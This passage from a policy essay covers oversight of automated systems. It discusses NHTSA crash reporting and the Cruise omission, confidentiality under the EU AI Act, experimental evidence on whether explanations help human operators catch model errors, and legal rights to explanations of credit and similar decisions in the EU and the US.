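This kind of supervision also has a narrower aim than the AI Act. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". A scoring model could predict defaults very well and pass every validation test while still refusing one ethnic group far more often than another, and a validator looking for losses would have no particular reason to notice.

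### Crash reports that led to recalls

In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated system was driving or had been within the previous 30 seconds. The order covers self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a human watches the road. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the agency's older reporting rules were inadequate for this purpose because companies filed reports only quarterly, did not identify vehicles with automated systems, and could leave out a death unless someone had alleged a defect.

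Crash reports filed under the order have since contributed to several investigations. NHTSA examined Zoox, a robotaxi company, over cars that braked hard unnecessarily. Zoox recalled the software and updated every affected car by November 7, 2024. NHTSA then closed the case, relying partly on Zoox's own data showing that the fix had worked.

A larger investigation began in May 2024 with 22 reports about Waymo's robotaxis, 17 of them about collisions. Waymo had filed collision reports under the order, but NHTSA learned from public sources about other incidents, such as cars driving in the opposing lane. A year later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), Waymo recalled 1,212 driving systems because the software could steer cars into chains and gates, though nobody had been hurt in these collisions. The agency closed the investigation in July 2025, citing that recall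 and an earlier one over a collision with a utility pole (The Star, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025).

The recall covered software older than a version Waymo released in November 2024, so a fix existed about six months after the investigation opened. Waymo might have made the fix anyway, since it could see its own cars hitting gates. But the reports helped NHTSA ask about a pattern before anyone was injured, which it could hardly have done with the older quarterly filings.

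Tesla's case has moved more slowly. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation after four reports of crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal, involving the company's "Full Self-Driving" assistance system. NHTSA later upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, with nine incidents on file.

The order covers only crashes on public roads. NHTSA learned from the media that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). It also knew of several alleged crashes involving Tesla's Smart Summon, which moves a car with no one in the driver's seat, but noted that Tesla had reported none under the order.

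### The 2025 changes

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed crash-reporting rules starting June 16, 2025. Companies now have five days, instead of one, to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to the hospital, or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. They no longer have to send an update within ten days, report most minor scrapes, or file a monthly statement if they had nothing to report. The agency expects the annual paperwork to fall from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

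The NHTSA statement gives two reasons for dropping the one-day reporting deadline. Its staff often took several days to follow up, and most companies contacted the agency directly about the worst crashes. The first reason is persuasive, since a faster report helps little if staff don't follow up for days, but the second relies on companies to volunteer the crashes that could hurt them most.

Ending the monthly statement may do more damage. Previously, a company that declared no crashes after having one would have made a false statement. Now a company that files nothing may have had no crashes or may have failed to report them.

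### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise contacted its regulators the next day, but its first reports to NHTSA described the collision and left out the dragging.

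California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it the video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise replied that it had played the full video. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the end of the video clearly, and that Cruise's staff had not pointed out the dragging to them.

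The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty. It also admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, in a settlement with the Justice Department that included a $500,000 criminal fine. Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise more than the penalties did, because General Motors had spent billions of dollars on the company.

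A prompt filing that described only the first part of the crash would have misled anyone with nothing to compare it with. Regulators caught the omission because the car had recorded video and two agencies talked to each other. The case also weakens NHTSA's second reason for relaxing the deadline, because Cruise contacted its regulators quickly and still left out the most important fact.

Late filing is another problem. In 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after finding that the company had submitted many crash reports several months or more after the crashes, according to the agency's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). Penalties for late, incomplete or false reports can now reach $27,874 per violation per day, but NHTSA can impose them only if it discovers the violation.

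### Does secrecy protect the public or the provider?

*Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) argues that the AI Act offers a weak substitute for real openness. It distinguishes disclosure, in which outsiders see the documents themselves, from communication, in which a company describes something it keeps hidden. Most explanations of complex models are communication, because they come from a second program chosen and run by the provider, which has a stake in the result. The provider can also meet its duties to customers with instructions and accuracy figures that reveal little about how the system works. Authorities may see more, but the law requires them to keep it secret.

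One example is the Dutch tax authority, which used a learning algorithm to help assess claims for childcare benefits. The algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background, and the resulting false accusations drove families into bankruptcy. Victims who challenged the system were told that officials could not access the algorithm's inputs.

Busuioc and colleagues, writing about the Commission's 2021 draft, complained that nobody outside the provider checks its account. The complaint still holds for customers and the public, but it is too strong for regulators under the final Act, because authorities can obtain the data, test the system and fine a company for misleading answers. However, providers of credit and hiring systems write and assess their own files, so an outside check happens only if an authority chooses to make one.

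The complaint about secrecy has held up better. Authorities' duty of confidentiality took effect more than two years before the requirement for credit and hiring systems to have technical files. Under the European Union's amendments, officials can use information collected under the AI Act to enforce the separate law on online platforms only if the company agrees. But the AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and fines and name the companies. It has no similar duty to publish its reasons when it declines to investigate, so the public will know least about those cases.

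The usual argument for confidentiality is that it makes fuller disclosure possible. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a chapter from a European training course on AI and data protection, describes a trade in which authorities protect companies' secrets from rivals and from people who would game the system, and companies are expected to be forthright in return. Companies that fail to keep or supply information can face penalties. American banking law similarly lets a bank show its supervisors legally privileged papers without losing the privilege against anyone else.

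The reply is convincing for source code and training data, which a competitor could copy. The CFPB's lending reviews suggest how confidential access can work. Its examiners studied lenders' models in confidence, then published their findings without naming the companies. The reply is much weaker for facts that a company wants to hide from the regulator itself. The dragging was not a trade secret, and a promise of confidentiality would not have removed Cruise's reason to leave it out.

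NHTSA's order also shows that a regulator can compel useful reports without promising to keep them secret. The agency makes most of each crash report public, and companies can request confidentiality for only three items. Unfortunately, one of these is the written narrative, where a witness or journalist would be most likely to notice an omission like Cruise's.

A sensible division would keep code and raw data confidential but publish the facts of each incident and a summary of the regulator's findings. That would meet much of Busuioc and colleagues' objection.

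### Too few people to read the files

These powers matter only if regulators have staff with the time and skill to use them. CFPB examiners could show that card lenders had fairer options only because the examiners could build alternative models themselves. An agency without such staff can receive the same files and still miss the problem. New York City has barely enforced its law on automated hiring tools, even though the law requires employers to publish audits.

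The European Union said it postponed the high-risk duties partly because national authorities were set up late. Under its amendments, the Commission is also to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, though only within the normal budget process. In the United States, NHTSA said that layoffs would not affect its Tesla investigations, according to Land Line, a trucking magazine. The agency later upgraded its investigation of crashes in poor visibility, but the preliminary stage had taken about a year and a half.

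The AI Office can hire outside experts and auditors, which should help with unfamiliar systems. It can recover its costs from a company only in cases of non-compliance, so it must pay for inspections that find nothing wrong out of its own budget. An office short of money will be tempted to cut those first. Companies that no longer expected an inspection would have less reason to keep their files accurate.

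## What expert operators are owed

The loan officer who handles the refused applicant has only one score and a few minutes to judge whether it is right, while a regulator can spend months on a model. An operator's task is to accept good outputs and reject bad ones, so an explanation succeeds if it helps them do this more accurately. If it only makes them trust the model more, they will accept more bad outputs as well as more good ones.

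Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Suppose a model assesses 100 cases and gets 80 right. Each case has a yes-or-no answer, so an operator who rejects an output gives the opposite answer. One operator accepts every output. Another checks each case and catches 10 of the model's 20 errors, but also rejects 15 correct outputs. The last column shows the second operator after her employer adds explanations that make her more likely to accept any output, right or wrong.

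| | Accepts everything | Checks each case | Checks, but trusts the model more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 80 | 65 | 75 |
| Correct outputs rejected (under-reliance) | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (over-reliance) | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Right decisions | 80 | 75 | 80 |

The careful operator makes more mistakes than the one who accepts every output. With explanations, she gets five more cases right but catches only half as many of the model's errors. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Accepting a wrong output might be three times as bad as rejecting a correct one, for example when the output clears a patient of cancer. If each wrong acceptance therefore counts as three mistakes, the careful operator does best without explanations, with a total of 45, compared with 50 with explanations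 and 60 for the operator who accepts everything. Experiments on explanations therefore need to report both kinds of mistake, but many report only overall accuracy or how much people trusted the system.

### The early experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some people could see its formula as well as its prediction. People who saw the formula with two facts were better at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see a formula were also worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, which the researchers thought was probably due to information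 overload.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out that in earlier studies favoring explanations, the AI was often much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their scores. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, they used an AI about as accurate as the participants, who judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from the American law school admission test. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and teams given explanations did no better than teams that saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

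Both experiments used members of the public, and doctors might be better at spotting a bad explanation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in the medical journal JAMA. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked about three possible causes, including pneumonia. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model's result.

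The researchers also gave the clinicians deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The heatmaps for a biased model highlighted features unrelated to the disease, but seeing this evidence of the fault did little to protect the clinicians.

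Operators' opinions are a poor guide to whether an explanation works. In a 2023 experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors each chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients. The AI's suggestions significantly changed what they prescribed. Also showing the factors behind a suggestion had no further effect, and the doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness were unrelated to whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions. Similarly, explanations made the Portuguese job counselors described earlier more confident while their decisions got slightly worse.

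### Newer trials, including language models

Hospitals now have far more AI tools than in 2021, but good evidence on explaining them is still scarce. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with the prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the heatmap brought it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant.

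Researchers often measure something else, as two of the other seven did. One compared how explanation methods affected the understanding, trust and satisfaction of 118 non-experts. The other surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated heatmaps as understandable and trustworthy. Neither result shows whether anyone would catch a wrong diagnosis.

Explanations don't always increase trust, either. In a November 2025 study, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy from scans with a model's help. They spent about 17 seconds on each image with the prediction alone and 20 when an explanation was added, not a significant difference. By the end, their comfort with using such models at work had fallen from 4.3 to 3.5 on a five-point scale. Neither lower nor higher trust shows that clinicians can tell the model's correct predictions from its wrong ones.

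*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how a language model's written explanations affected 308 people's reliance on its answers. Explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave its sources, or when its explanation contained an inconsistency.

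*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake in 240 people who had some experience of buying or judging used cars but were not professional dealers or appraisers. Each participant decided whether 16 asking prices were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, had assessed every car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. The researchers selected the cars so that the combined verdict was right in 75% of cases. Everyone saw the combined verdict. Some also saw the two separate verdicts, some saw written explanations, and some saw both.

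| Change to the display | Correct verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Adding written explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% (no detectable change) |
| Adding the two separate verdicts | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |

Explanations raised overall accuracy by about three percentage points, which only just passed the test the researchers had set in advance. Most of the gain came from participants agreeing more often with a model that was usually right. Participants' decisions did not change when the separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications clashed, even though a clash seems like a reason to check more carefully. When the two verdicts matched, participants accepted the combined verdict more often, although the researchers had made sure that it was no more likely to be right.

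The group that saw everything did best, with 66.9% of its decisions correct, but participants who accepted every verdict without reading anything would have averaged 75%. Across the whole experiment, participants overrode the model 30.5% of the time, and about two-thirds of those overrides were mistakes. Displaying the separate verdicts increased the number of correct decisions, but that count treats rejecting a correct verdict and accepting a wrong one as equally bad. On these figures, the display would do net harm wherever accepting a wrong verdict was more than about two and a half times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

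These participants were amateurs with little at stake, and skilled operators can add more. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI. This is worrying for human oversight, because fewer operators will be better than the AI as models improve. Another meta-analysis, which Mishra and colleagues cite, found that AI help improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the AI's predictions didn't improve it further.

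### Why highlighting features does so little

A heatmap or a list of the main factors behind a score shows what influenced the model, but the operator needs to know whether the model's output is correct. For example, a heatmap can mark the right shadow on a lung even when the model has misclassified a scar as a tumor.

In the loan case, the officer can see that the applicant scored 584 mainly because she has been in her current job for four months. That explanation is accurate, but it would be equally accurate if she were certain to repay. Her employer has just confirmed a new contract, which is the fact most likely to change the officer's mind. No list of reasons for the score can include the contract, because it is not in the model's data.

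An explanation helps an operator tell correct outputs from wrong ones only if it tends to look different when the output is wrong. Suppose 80% of a model's outputs are correct, and its explanations look convincing 90% of the time whether the output is right or wrong. An operator who sees a convincing explanation should still believe there is an 80% chance that the output is correct. If explanations of wrong outputs looked convincing only 45% of the time, a convincing one would raise the chance to 89% and an unconvincing one would lower it to 42%, so the operator would know to check the outputs with unconvincing explanations.

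Written explanations from language models are especially at risk of failing this test, because a model can produce a plausible argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In the used-car experiment, every explained wrong verdict came with a fluent argument. The heatmaps in Jabbour and colleagues' trial did look different when the model was biased, but to notice this, a clinician had to know what a sound heatmap would look like and take the time to compare.

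### Where explanations have helped

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found a benefit, but the researchers used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anything that made clinicians more willing to accept advice would have improved accuracy. The study is good evidence that explanations can reduce under-reliance, which is useful where staff ignore a reliable tool. It can't show how the same explanations would affect clinicians when the tool is wrong.

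Better counter-evidence comes from a more artificial task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked 731 people to solve mazes with an AI's help. In hard mazes, explanations did reduce over-reliance if they made checking the AI's answer easier than solving the maze. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and accept the answer when checking takes too much effort.

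This fits Kim and colleagues' finding about sources, since following a link is usually easier than researching the question again. It also suggests a better explanation to give the loan officer. A line such as "monthly income used: $2,400" would let him compare the model's figure with the applicant's pay slip in a few seconds. A ranking of several hundred factors by their influence on the score would give him nothing to compare.

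### What works better

Telling operators where a model tends to fail is among the more promising alternatives. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports a study in which 225 people tried to spot fake reviews or classify satellite images or birds. Some received short descriptions of the kinds of cases the AI handled badly or well. The descriptions could raise accuracy by helping people recognize the AI's failures and encouraging them to rely on it where it was strong. A loan officer who knew that the model often underrated people who had just changed jobs would have a reason to look again at a score of 584, and could safely spend less time on other refusals.

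Operators may need practice to use such information. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) built a training session from a model's known strengths and weaknesses. People who took it became about 5% more accurate at spotting traffic lights in blurred pictures with an AI's help. People who received recommendations about when to trust the AI, but no training, became slower and less accurate. The training did not help on a second task, answering exam-style questions, so an employer can't assume that a course that worked for one task will work for another.

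A model can also report how sure it is. Its confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 90% of its "90% sure" outputs are correct. Calibrated confidence passes the test that feature highlights fail, because it is lower on average when the output is wrong. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that confidence scores led people to rely on an AI more when it was more likely to be right. But participants' decisions didn't become more accurate overall, probably because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. Knowing that an output is doubtful helps only if the operator or a colleague has another way to settle the case. A model can also be calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for some groups. A lender's model could be right on 90%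 of its "90% sure" outputs across all applicants but on only 70% of those for people in new jobs.

The last approach is to have the operator decide before seeing the AI's output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two similar measures, which they call cognitive forcing, in *To Trust or to Think*. The measures reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants disliked the most effective ones. A radiologist with hundreds of images to read has reason to dislike them too, since the AI was meant largely to save time. A hospital could limit the extra time by requiring an independent first opinion only when the model's confidence is low, plus in a random sample of other cases to catch errors the model makes with high confidence.

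### Instructions and oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act puts more weight on this kind of information than on explaining each result. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to come with instructions for use that cover their intended purpose, their accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which they could cause harm and, where appropriate, how well they perform for particular groups. The instructions must also help the organization using the system to interpret its output. They have to include information that would explain individual outputs only "where applicable".

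Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), and disregard, override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

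An operator's authority to overrule the system is easy to overlook. A loan officer who needs two signatures to overrule a score, or whose manager counts his overrides against him, will accept scores he doubts, however good the instructions are. The requirement that operators be aware of automation bias is much weaker, because an operator can know that people trust machines too readily and still not know which of today's 40 outputs is wrong.

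The instructions also go to the employer and may never reach the operator in a usable form. The Act does not expressly require anyone to test whether operators who have the instructions and training catch more of the system's errors. A provider could accurately describe its model's weaknesses on page 60 of a manual, and a hospital could hold an annual training day, without changing any diagnoses. These duties, like the others for high-risk systems, will not apply before December 2027.

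### The American label for clinical AI

From January 2025, a US rule required federally certified health record software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to make 31 "source attributes" available to its users. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), these attributes included the tool's developer and funder, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and its training and test data. The software had to show users a plain-language description on the screen itself or let them reach it by clicking through or following a link.

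The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which wrote the rule, proposed in December 2025 to remove the requirement. Its final rule, published on October 28, 2026, ends the requirement on December 28. The final rule abolishes 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 ONC first proposed. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it still removes both the source attributes and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

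When ONC introduced the rule, it predicted that better sepsis tools alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years. It later argued mainly that clinicians weren't reading the labels. Less than a year after the requirement began, it reported no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened a source attribute. The California Department of Justice (2026) replied that providers had told its investigators they needed clear information from software companies, and that many hospitals were relying on vendors' own assurances that their tools were unbiased. The department argued that ONC should improve the labels if they were hard to use.

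The lack of public evidence proves little, because nobody had to publish how often users opened the labels. But ONC was probably right about bedside clinicians. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert has to decide whether this patient has sepsis, and a link to 31 facts about the tool does not answer that question. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the final rule, accepts this point and argues that the label's real readers were the hospital teams that choose and monitor such tools.

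Some of the 31 facts could have helped the nurse if the software had shown them at the right moment. For example, if a tool's developers have tested it only on adults and the patient is 15, the software could display that next to the alert. The old rule required the information to be supplied but didn't require anyone to connect it to a patient. ONC could have required that too, but instead it removed the requirement to supply the information.

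### Measuring the operator's work

Hospitals and lenders can still find out how well their staff sort a model's outputs, but few of their records are enough to show this. Nonalgorithmic describes figures from a trial in which Medicare, the American health program for older people, uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed cases. The clinicians therefore reversed more than half of the AI's decisions not to approve.

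The reviewers did not accept everything, but the figures do not show how many of their reversals were right or how many of the AI's approvals were wrong. To measure how often operators are right or wrong when they accept or reject an output, an organization has to take random samples of both accepted and rejected outputs and compare them with an independent judgment or with what later happened to the patient or borrower. A lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, but it could approve a small random share of those it would otherwise refuse to find out.

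## What affected people are owed

An explanation can help a refused loan applicant contest a wrong decision, because she may be the only person who knows that she paid off a debt in her file or was confused with someone else. If the refusal was correct under the lender's rules, she can use the explanation to see what to change before she applies again.

### Two rights in European data law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, entitles people to a copy of the data an organization holds about them. If the organization makes decisions by automated means alone, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences they can expect.

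Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. One of the law's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right doesn't cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by another law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organization relying on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

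Until 2023, many credit applicants risked having no right to an explanation from either the lender or the credit agency. A German lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that lenders made the decisions. On that view, nobody owed OQ an explanation, because SCHUFA hadn't made the decision and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

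The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender draws strongly on the score. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds a company even if no customer invokes it.

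The car lender in the earlier example uses its own model, and a loan officer looks at each score, so a European court would have to decide whether the officer had a real part in the decision. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a similar question before an Amsterdam appeal court, where four drivers challenged Uber's deactivation of their accounts after its systems had flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention, because it had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. By that standard, a loan officer who needs two signatures to overrule a score might not count as a human decision-maker either.

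### What the explanation must contain

The CJEU's main ruling on explanations arose from a dispute over a phone contract for €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency gave her information that made her credit look very good, and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this explanation was inadequate. The agency provided nothing further, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already done enough.

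CK went to court again. An expert appointed by the second court thought CK needed the data used about her, the formula, the value given to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought she would also need a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after her own, to check that this information was true.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to a person's data, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and to contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation meets this duty. The system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the outcome could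 be enough. She can check the data using her separate right to a copy of it.

This suits the person who has to read the explanation but gives her little way to test it. The Austrian court had worried that companies could supply false information, and CK's experience made that worry reasonable. The ruling required Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the profile it had shown her and the one that led to the refusal. But CK could ask about that difference only because the two results contradicted each other so plainly. A more careful company could give a false explanation that matched its decision.

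The ruling's treatment of trade secrets partly answers this problem. A company that considers some of the information secret, or that would have to reveal other people's data, must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. A country cannot decide in advance in favor of secrecy, as Austrian law generally did. A body with the power to act can therefore examine the formula even if CK never sees it, though usually only after she has complained.

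### Decisions that people make with AI

The AI Act adds a right for cases when a human makes the final decision. Under Article 86, a person can ask the organization using a high-risk system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Credit scoring is on the list of high-risk uses, so a European car lender could not avoid the duty to explain by having an officer approve every refusal.

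Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It also depends on the definition of high-risk systems, which does not take effect until December 2027 under the Act's amended timetable, so applicants can hardly rely on the article before then.

### The American refusal letter

American credit law requires lenders to explain refusals whether or not they use AI. A lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving her complete application. The notice must give the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific. The law firm Goodwin (2022) notes that a lender cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

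The official commentary on the rule requires less detail. A lender can name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The applicant would learn that her address history mattered, but not how many more years she needed.

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB confirmed that lenders owe applicants specific reasons for a refusal even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. In 2023 it told lenders to give the true reason if a sample form didn't contain it, instead of ticking the nearest item. It withdrew the 2022 circular on May 12, 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The law firm WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* describes the withdrawal of several guidance documents on refusals that involve AI.

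The duty remains, because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements the Act. When the 2022 circular appeared, a credit union association said it contained no new interpretation of Regulation B, according to CU Times' *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning* (2022). Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) lists three major changes in the 2026 rewrite of Regulation B, and none of them concerns these notices. Still, a lender may now have less reason to expect the CFPB to check whether its stated reasons are true.

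Job applicants have no equally general federal right to reasons, although New York City requires employers to notify candidates about certain automated hiring tools.

| Right | When it applies | What the person gets | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | A system decides alone, or its score largely settles the decision | An explanation of how the system used her data, on request | In force, with changes under negotiation |
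| GDPR Article 22 | As above | Protection against such decisions, with a right to contest those made under a contract or by consent | In force, with changes under negotiation |
| AI Act Article 86 | A person or system uses high-risk AI to make a harmful decision | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| US adverse-action notice | A lender refuses credit, with or without AI | The main reasons, in the notice or on request | In force, without the CFPB's guidance on AI |

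### Working back from a refusal

The CJEU's suggestion about different data closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, which names changes to a person's data that would have reversed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed these explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result in future, without making the company publish its model.

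Suppose a second lender has a model simple enough to work through by hand:

Score = 300 + 4 × income in thousands − 200 × debt ratio + 10 × years at address

The debt ratio is a person's total debts divided by her annual income. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 420. One applicant earns $30,000, owes $15,000 and has lived at her address for two years. Her score is 300 + 120 − 100 + 20 = 340, which is 80 points too low. Each of the following changes would bring her score to exactly 420.

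| Change in the model | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Income from 30 to 50 | A raise of $20,000 |
| Debt ratio from 0.5 to 0.1 | Repaying $12,000 |
| Years at address from 2 to 10 | Staying put for eight more years |
| Income to 40 and debt ratio to 0.3 | A raise of $10,000 and repaying $3,000 |

This is far more useful than a letter that cites "debt ratio". The applicant can compare the options, and may find the last one most realistic. She can also spot a mistake. If she repaid $12,000 last month and the lender still lists her debt ratio as 0.5, she has grounds to contest the refusal at once.

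But the first row is misleading as advice because it raises her income and holds her debt ratio fixed, although a raise would lower the ratio too. If she still owed $15,000, she would reach 420 with an income of about $42,600. The lender could truthfully tell her that an income of $50,000 would have been enough, and she might turn down a lower-paying job that would have got her the loan.

Recommended changes can also stop working when the developer updates the model with new data, as *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, 2020) found. An applicant who spends a year paying off debts may return to find a different formula or a higher cutoff. A lender could prevent this by promising to approve applicants who meet the stated target within a fixed period.

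### Seventy true explanations

Suppose the same lender receives 100 applications from each of two ethnic groups. All 200 applicants earn $40,000 and have a debt ratio of 0.3, so each has 400 points before the lender counts the years at their address. Each therefore needs two years there to be approved. The same share of each group would repay, but more people in the second group rent and have to move often. In the first group, 80 people have been at their address for at least two years, compared with 50 in the second.

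The lender refuses 20 people in the first group and 50 in the second. It could truthfully give all 70 the same explanation, that two years at their current address would have been enough for approval. None of them could tell from that explanation that the lender had refused the second group two and a half times as often as the first, or that time at an address might be a poor predictor of whether someone repays.

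A person needs the results for both groups to see the gap, and can act on it only if a law treats it as a problem. The CFPB has removed the effects test from Regulation B, but borrowers may still try to bring claims based on such gaps under the credit statute itself, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* adds that many state laws still recognize these claims. But a borrower would have to suspect unequal treatment before suing, and her refusal letter would give her no reason to suspect it.

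### Few people contest, and many of them win

There is little direct evidence on how often people use these rights against AI systems, but one study tested the answers companies give. For *Explaining automated decision-making* (2022), Dexe and colleagues recruited insurance customers to ask 26 companies in five European countries how they set premiums. The answers had shortcomings and omissions, which the researchers attributed partly to the vagueness of the law. The customers asked before the CJEU had explained what Article 15(1)(h) requires, so companies may answer better now.

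American health insurance offers better data on how often people contest decisions, though the data cover all denials, whether or not AI was involved. KFF, a health policy research organization, reported in *Use of Prior Authorization in Medicare Advantage Exceeded 46 Million Requests in 2022* (2024) that private Medicare plans denied 3.4 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and doctors appealed only 9.9% of the denials. The plans fully or partly reversed 83.2% of the appealed denials, about 280,000.

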